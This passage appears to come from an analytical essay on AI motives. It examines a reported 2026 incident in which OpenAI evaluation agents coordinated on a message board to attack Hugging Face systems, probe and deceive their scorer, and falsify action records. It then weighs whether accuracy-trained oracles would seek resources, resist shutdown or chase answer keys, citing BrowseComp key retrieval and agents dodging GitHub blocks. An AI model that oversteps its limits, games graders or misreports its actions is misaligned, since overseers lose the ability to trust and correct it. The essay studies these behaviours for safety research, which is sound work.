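One agent weighed the group's interests against its own score. It had proposed an experiment to find out how the scoring worked and set it up in its own run. It then estimated that the experiment might have more than a 20% chance of spoiling its result and would help in fewer than 5% of cases, and it removed the whole setup minutes before submitting.

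Other agents instead volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their runs this way. Some experiments could send back information only after the volunteer had stopped running and could no longer use it. One agent described its contribution as altruistic for this reason. Agents also passed on their notes as their time ran out. The investigators didn't notice agents leaving the general research to others to work on their own tasks, though a purely selfish agent had good reason to do so.

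However, many of the volunteers thought they had already failed. Suppose an experiment would destroy an agent's chance of passing. If the agent believes that chance is 30%, it has something to lose by volunteering. If it believes the chance is zero, it has no reason to refuse, even if it cares only about its own score. A faint preference for helping, or just a request from another agent, would then be enough to make it volunteer.

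The organisers looked for agents in this position, recruiting some that had little time left and others that had already seen the string and so expected the scorer to disqualify them. One of these judged its own utility to be "maybe already near zero" and called the sacrifice rational. It could still have passed under OpenAI's actual scoring rule, but its motive depended on what it believed.

That makes the sacrifices weaker evidence against the agents being selfish, but they are still evidence. An agent with nothing to lose still needs a reason to do the work, and the agent that called its sacrifice rational had a very large budget left for further attempts. Another agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours because its gut feeling was against throwing away its remaining time. A fellow agent told it that its score was already lost and that the information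 would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent then seems to have run the experiment, although the investigators didn't confirm this. An agent that wanted only its own score would have had no reason to care about saving hundreds.

### What training had already rewarded

OpenAI's explanation starts with training. Its technical report on the incident describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. Another had to set a post on a test website to a particular time, but the site had no setting for this, so it took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

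The message board had a precedent too. In May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents to upload a file it needed but couldn't reach. Others found the note and began leaving their own. The research model was in training while this earlier board existed.

*The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (Huckins, 2026) explains that if a model completed a task in May after using the board, training made it more likely to use another board later. Eric Wallace, of OpenAI's alignment team, told Huckins that the team had found behaviour in training related to almost everything that worried them in the evaluation.

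OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from a training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe systems outside the permitted limits became more common during the run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

We would expect this from Turner's account of reinforcement. But OpenAI hasn't compared the research model with one that never received these rewards, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour the rewards caused. Reinforcement also can't explain why an agent did any of these things for the first time. OpenAI suspects that the communication was an extension of a skill it had deliberately taught the models, which was delegating work to other agents through an official tool.

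Habits of persisting, probing and cooperating can explain why a stuck agent searched its surroundings, found the board and joined in. They explain less well why agents kept going once they had the right string. The agents kept going because of a belief about the scorer, which came from a paper some of them had read during the evaluation. They then designed projects around the check they expected, and warned newcomers not to look at the string in case looking disqualified them. A habit of hacking alone wouldn't adapt to a new belief in this way.

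Training may have strengthened the agents' tendency to reason about the scorer, as in the two-weight model. What the agents chose to falsify may be a sign of this. They wanted to alter the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. The investigators suggest that the agents may have learned this in training, because OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise what models write in their reasoning.

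In a later test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. This result is harder to interpret. The attacks might be a habit tied to bare test environments. But a model that wanted a high score might also attack less if it took the added instructions as a sign that the grader would penalise hacking.

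Astral Codex Ten's essay *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before the investigators reported, combines the two explanations. It suggests that a model trained on task success would want to succeed at its current task, to do the kinds of things that had worked before, and to gain abilities useful for success in general. The later findings fit this fairly well, but the essay leaves out the agents' willingness to fail for each other.

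### Whether they wanted a pass for the group

The agents may instead have wanted as many of them as possible to pass. This best explains the sacrifices and the argument about saving hundreds. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and worked to gain access and information for the group.

Most of the cooperation is less informative about what the agents were after, because a cheat that worked on every task would also help the agent that found it. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the sample gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack. Agents also tended to prefer work that might help with their own task.

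Some of what looks like loyalty may have been obedience. A quarter of the sample joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work. One agent hesitated because nobody had authorised an attack on an outside company. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent took this as authorisation and continued. The agent that tried to put off its experiment had earlier reasoned that it should "obey collective". Since OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents, the agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions without caring much about the group's results.

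No single motive explains everything the agents did. The best explanation is that most of them wanted to pass their own task, and many would also work for other agents when their own chances seemed poor or when another agent asked. Training can explain where they got their methods and perhaps why they cooperated so readily. A better test of loyalty would be whether an agent that expected to pass would give that up for the others. The closest case is the agent that removed its experiment. It protected its own result, but it is only one agent.

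The attack also resembles what Turner forecast, but it doesn't settle whether the forecast is right. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records, which is close to the forecast's condition that the agent deceive whatever assigns the score, although all the examples the investigators found were small tests. The forecast also requires a clear choice between reward and finished work, which an agent with an impossible task never has.

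### What the transcripts can't settle

The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves, and their remit didn't cover how training had shaped its behaviour. They had to infer its motives from what it wrote during the incident. Most of the transcripts were too long for a person to read in full, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to do most of the reading.

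GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. The investigators worry that its summaries made the agents' reasoning seem more charitable, and their coordination more impressive, than it was, which would favour the idea that the agents were working for the group. They also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. Because OpenAI let them publish only thirty excerpts of the original reasoning, many of the other passages are paraphrases, and the investigators were unsure what some of them meant.

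Contraptions' *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes a dispute over whether these records show the beginnings of a machine civilisation or an ordinary security failure. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model reading the same messages, so once a few had used words like "swarm" and "collective", which make the first reading seem more plausible, others were likely to repeat them. For the same reason, the mentions of the scorer by 97 agents are not independent pieces of evidence.

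A large share of the agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators think something outside the agents' control shut them down, probably before they could submit. We therefore don't know whether an agent with a cheat it trusted would have used it at once or stayed to help the others.

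## Whether a trained question-answerer comes to want accuracy

A system that only answers questions has far less to work with than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which had tools, a network and several days. Some people who worry about powerful AI have proposed building such a system for that reason. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) calls a system an Oracle AI if it acts on the world only through its answers, and finds that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. A common argument that oracles are dangerous assumes that a system trained to be accurate will want accuracy.

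### The oracle that wants to be right

Suppose a system does whatever will make as many of its answers correct as possible. If it has a 70% chance of getting a certain hard question right with its current computers, and would have a 90% chance with a hundred times as many, it has a reason to acquire more. It also has a reason to collect more data and to stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. Controlling which questions it is asked would help even more, because it could then make sure they were all as easy as two plus two.

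An oracle confined to its own computer can still affect the world, because people read its answers and act on them. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, describe an oracle that forecasts a company's profit. Investors and customers see the forecast, so the actual profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicted. If the company was going to make 6 and the oracle predicts 6, the profit is 7.8 and the forecast is wrong. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle that maximizes the accuracy of its published forecasts will predict 10.5 and raise the company's profit by three-quarters.

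Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if made, and the most accurate one may be the worst for everyone else. Suppose that forecasting a 50% chance of a bank run makes the chance 50%, and forecasting 95% makes it 95%. The quadratic rule, a common way to score forecasts, penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. The average penalty is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and about 0.05 for the 95% forecast. A system that cared only about its score would forecast 95% and very probably cause a run.

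The best-scoring forecast may not be honest, because a forecaster can score higher by exaggerating if the exaggeration makes the outcome more predictable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) uses simulations to examine how the inaccuracy of such forecasts depends on the forecaster's influence over the outcome.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt et al., 2019) shows formally that a question-answerer has an incentive to influence the world if its reward depends on whether its answer turns out to be right. It can do so through its readers. But the paper also notes that developers can build question-answerers without long-term goals. All of these results describe what a system would do if it chose its answers to get the best score, but they don't show that training produces such a system.

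### Karnofsky's tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He complained that the organisation treated every advanced AI as an agent with something to maximize.

The counterexample was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who doesn't like the route can ignore it or change the settings. Nothing in this process would lead the program to trick anyone into taking the recommended route.

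Karnofsky compared the instructions of an agent with those of a tool. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports the result. The tool's data are fixed, so if more data would improve the answer, it can only recommend collecting them. For the hard question above, a tool could report that it is 70% confident and that more computers would probably raise this to 90%, but its instructions don't include getting them. Karnofsky called it a category error to describe such a program as wanting anything.

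Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, had already argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that answering questions only seems separable from the optimization that produces the answers. He argued that an AI needs goals to decide what to learn and how to think. Karnofsky found this argument too vague to count against software like Google Maps.

Yudkowsky's longer answer, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, focuses on the reporting step. If a chess program recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a search through billions of positions. A useful tool must therefore select an explanation, perhaps by predicting what the user will come to believe. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and dies, so the prediction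 comes true and the disease is gone at no cost.

The example shows that "just report the answer" can hide a hard design problem. But the example works only if the system selects its reports to bring about a particular outcome, and whether it would do so is the point in dispute. Karnofsky's argument also has a gap, because it applies only where programmers can separate the calculation from the action, and he conceded that some routes to advanced AI might not allow this.

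When a neural network is trained to answer questions, no programmer writes one step that scores the possible answers and another that displays the winner. A chat window may only display text, but the computation that chose the text is whatever training happened to favour. Karnofsky's argument therefore shows that a system can answer questions well without wanting to be right, but not whether a particular trained system wants to be right.

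### Four things that accuracy training could produce

Training the question-answerer with a reward of 1 for matching an answer key and 0 otherwise could produce at least four different kinds of system.

A trained question-answerer might acquire only a tendency to answer correctly. When asked for the capital of Australia, such a system would retrieve "Canberra" and write it down. If it lacked the relevant fact, it would get the question wrong. It wouldn't compare a future in which its answer is right with one in which it is wrong, so it would have no reason to acquire computers to improve its accuracy.

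A trained question-answerer might instead have the *goal that this answer be correct*. It would then judge each possible step, such as checking a sum or looking up a source, by how much it improves that answer. This goal can give the system a reason to acquire resources, but only ones it can obtain and use before it has to answer. The reason is also weak when the system is already nearly certain. If it is 99.9% sure that the answer is Canberra, more resources can raise its chance of being correct by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

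A hard enough question, though, could give an AI a strong reason to seek more resources. The discussion *What's the problem with Oracular AIs* imagines an AI that must explain how to build a perfect battery. It isn't yet clever enough and knows that someone will eventually switch it off, so it has a reason to escape, gather resources and act against anyone who might stop it. One participant replies that the system is myopic, meaning that it cares only about its immediate output, and that a myopic oracle wouldn't kill anyone.

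Both could be right, depending on what the system can do before it answers. Escaping can't improve the reply if the system can only write it and stop, but if the system can work for a week with an internet connection, a much more drastic plan may serve the same goal better. The battery example also assumes that the system has no competing goals. A system that also cared about its instructions would have a reason not to escape.

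The argument that oracles are dangerous depends on the system having a *goal of accuracy over all time*. Such a system has a lasting reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because computers it acquires today would improve every later answer. It would also have reason to make people ask easy questions, and to make them ask as fast as possible if it wants to maximize the number of correct answers rather than the share.

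Ordinary training does little to favour a goal of long-run accuracy over a goal of getting the current answer right, because the reward for each episode depends on the answer in that episode. A system that gave a wrong answer today to get more computers tomorrow would lose today's reward, and training would make that choice less likely. A system that wanted long-run accuracy but never made such a sacrifice in training would score as well as one that cared only about the current answer. Training wouldn't remove its goal, but something else would have to explain where the goal came from, such as pretraining or the system's reflection on its own aims.

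Finally, the system might have the *goal of being marked correct*. It would answer "Sydney" if it knew that the key listed Sydney. It has reason to acquire resources mainly to gain access to the key or the grader, since changing a mark may be easier than finding the truth. If it cares only about the current mark, it has little use for anything more, but if it cares about all its future marks, it has reason to take lasting control of the grader and could be as dangerous as the oracle that wants to be right forever.

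The first of these describes what the system does, and developers can observe it directly by asking questions and counting the correct answers. The other three are claims about why the system gives those answers.

### What the X-ray classifier had learned

A high score can reveal little about what a network has learned. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Rogero recounts that the networks detected it partly by recognizing scans from hospitals with higher rates of pneumonia, and that they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

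A made-up example shows how well this can work. Suppose half the scans come from a hospital where 40% of patients have pneumonia, and half from one where 2% do. A classifier that scored scans only by hospital would score every scan from the first hospital higher. Given a random scan with pneumonia and a random scan without, it would rank the pneumonia scan higher about 79% of the time, with ties broken by a coin toss. Within either hospital, it would do no better than chance.

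Using the hospital as evidence can be rational. A doctor who wanted to make correct diagnoses would also consider how common pneumonia was among the patients there, but would try to find out the new rate after moving to another hospital. The networks had no aim of diagnosing correctly, and kept applying what they had learned.

The developers trained for accuracy but got a system that neither wanted accuracy nor was reliably accurate. Rogero counts this as reward hacking and uses it to show that reward hacking doesn't require reinforcement learning, since the networks learned from labelled examples. The networks clearly had a tendency without a goal. But unlike a language model, a network that processes X-rays has no concept of a correct answer to care about, so the case can't rule out an accuracy goal in a language model.

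### Going after the answer key

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. According to Rogero's account of Anthropic's findings, the model sometimes worked out which benchmark its question came from, then used its internet access to look for the answers and decode them, which no X-ray classifier could have done. Anthropic documented two successful attempts to recover the answer key and sixteen failed ones, in separate runs.

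This looks much more like pursuing a goal than recognizing a hospital does. The model formed a theory about where the question came from and followed a plan based on it. We can't tell from the eighteen attempts how common this was, because that count excludes the runs in which the model never tried.

The model's goal is less clear. A model that wants its answer to be correct has a good reason to consult the answer key, since keys are usually right, and a model that wants to be marked correct has an even better reason. A strong habit of tracking down sources might also lead a model to the key, particularly in a test that consists of searching the web.

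A false entry in the answer key would help separate these motives. Suppose the key gave the wrong year for an event and the model had already found a document with the right one. A model that cared about the truth should give the year in the document, while one that cared about its mark should give the year in the key. The test would work only if the model recognized the entry as an error. Otherwise, a model that cared about the truth might also defer to the key, as people who want the truth often do.

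In the BrowseComp runs, the model sought information that would help it answer the current question, whatever its motive. This behavior is consistent with a goal of getting one answer right or earning one good score, but doesn't particularly support a goal of accuracy over all time. It shows that even a narrow goal can lead a system outside the task its developers intended.

Looking things up is also what most users want. Rogero describes an audit by the coding company Cursor of 731 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 attempted programming problems from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. An auditor model judged that in 63% of the successful solutions, Claude had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Finding an existing fix can be good work in ordinary programming, but it is a problem in a test because the tester wants to measure something else. A system whose goal is to be correct has no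 reason, from that goal, to care what the tester wants to measure.

### What a guess is worth

How developers score uncertainty affects what accuracy training produces. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Most tests encourage guessing because they give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, for example, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0.

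Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for errors. If the penalty is k and the chance of being right is p, a guess is worth

p − k(1 − p)

With a penalty of 3, the 30% guess is worth 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8, so the model does better to say that it doesn't know. Guessing pays only when p is greater than k/(1 + k):

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed | Value of a 30% guess | Value of an 80% guess |
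|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | above 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | above 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Training can build or remove a habit of guessing even if the model calculates none of this and has no view about its score. Suppose it is equally likely to guess or admit ignorance on questions where its guesses are right 30% of the time. Under the REINFORCE rule with a step size of 1, the log-odds of guessing rise by an average of 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 if errors carry no penalty, and fall by an average of 0.45 if the penalty is 3.

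A model that guesses when it is unsure may still want accuracy. People use "accuracy" to mean both giving correct answers and avoiding false statements. A model with the first aim would guess, because "I don't know" is never the correct answer, while a model with the second would decline. A reward that doesn't penalise wrong answers favours the first aim.

### Why modern answerers are more like agents

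Today's question-answerers are very different from the route planner in Karnofsky's example. Many of them reason at length before they answer, search the web, and learn through reinforcement from questions with checkable answers. Each of these features makes a system more likely to have a goal than one that just retrieves a fact.

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word, checked each letter and correctly found one. A model that reasons like this has to choose what to check and when to stop. If it sometimes chooses by considering what would make its answer more likely to be right, and that helps, reinforcement learning will strengthen this consideration along with the answer. This is a plausible way for training to produce the goal of getting the current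 answer right.

Harder questions may need something closer to research. Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky uses the example of the Rubik's Cube. People had long been able to solve it, but finding a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves took decades of mathematics and programming. A system that could answer such a question for the first time would have to invent methods, write programs and run them. Even if it only reported its result, it would have done a great deal of planning first.

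With search, a model can plan to look up information outside itself, as on the BrowseComp benchmark. It still has an incentive to guess if the grader gives no credit for admitting ignorance, because a guess can earn reward when the search fails.

Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models with more reinforcement learning tended to exploit tests more often. Some models that behaved well on standard tasks also cheated on harder versions. We would expect this if models had a goal and honest methods had stopped achieving it. But a model whose usual habits fail may also fall back on less common ones. The models in such comparisons also differ in more than their training method.

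The objection about flawed answer keys is harder to answer, but it supports a different conclusion. A system trained on a key with errors can learn to follow the key at the expense of the truth, as in the example with two weights. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to strengthen this tendency, and their o3 results are consistent with that.

A flawed answer key therefore makes a trained question-answerer more likely to want to be marked correct and less likely to want accuracy. That is a good reason to worry about such systems, but it is a different worry from the one about an oracle that pursues accuracy too far. The two call for different precautions, because more computers would help the oracle reach its goal, whereas a system that wants good marks may need only a copy of the key.

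### Training choices that change the case

Developers could train a model only to predict existing text. Its predictions during training can't change what comes next, so it gets no practice at making them come true. This also doesn't train the model to be accurate in the ordinary sense, because a model that predicts text well will reproduce the common errors people write down. Kalai and colleagues showed mathematically that some errors would remain even if all the training text were true. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives.

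A text predictor could still have a goal, so *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes ways to check. In one test, researchers tell the model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and how it will turn out. They repeat the test after saying that they will ignore the prediction. A model that favours simple experiments only when researchers will act on its prediction may be trying to make its own predictions accurate. These checks are proposals rather than results, and the argument that text predictors lack such a goal rests mostly on how the training works.

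Penalties for wrong answers have good theoretical support, but Kalai and colleagues did not run a training experiment on them. They want tests to state the penalty in the instructions, so that researchers can check whether a model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises. That behavior would be useful to users but wouldn't reveal the model's motive, because the model might be trying to get a better score or simply following the instructions.

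Penalties for wrong answers could even strengthen the reason to acquire resources in a system that really did maximize its score. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, and more computers would raise the system's chance of answering a question correctly from 70% to 90%. Without a penalty, the computers add 0.2 points to its expected score. With a penalty of 3 points, the system should decline to answer at 70% and score 0, but answer at 90% for an expected score of 0.6, so the computers add 0.6 points. Penalties discourage guessing, but developers shouldn't expect them to make such a system safe.

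Taking away a model's tools does more to keep it from acquiring resources, because it removes the means of getting them. Without internet access, Claude couldn't have searched for the BrowseComp key, whatever its goals. Partial restrictions are less dependable. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, its agents tried to get round the block with other commands. This evidence concerns what systems can do, and a model without tools may still have the same goals. It will also be worse at many of the questions people most want answered.

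Even without tools, a system can influence events through the people who read its forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest a *counterfactual oracle* for such cases, which learns only from forecasts that nobody sees. Everitt's group describes the same arrangement as a random choice between two modes, one where people read the answer but the system gets no reward for it, and one where the system gets a reward but nobody reads the answer. The system therefore has no reason to influence the world when its answer could do so.

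Armstrong and O'Rorke tried this with a very small neural network and the company whose profit depended on its forecast. The network learns only from cases where the forecast had no effect, which removes the incentive to predict 10.5. But readers have to understand that the forecast describes what would happen if it had no effect. A perfect counterfactual oracle would predict a profit of 6, and the company would make 7.8 once people had read the forecast.
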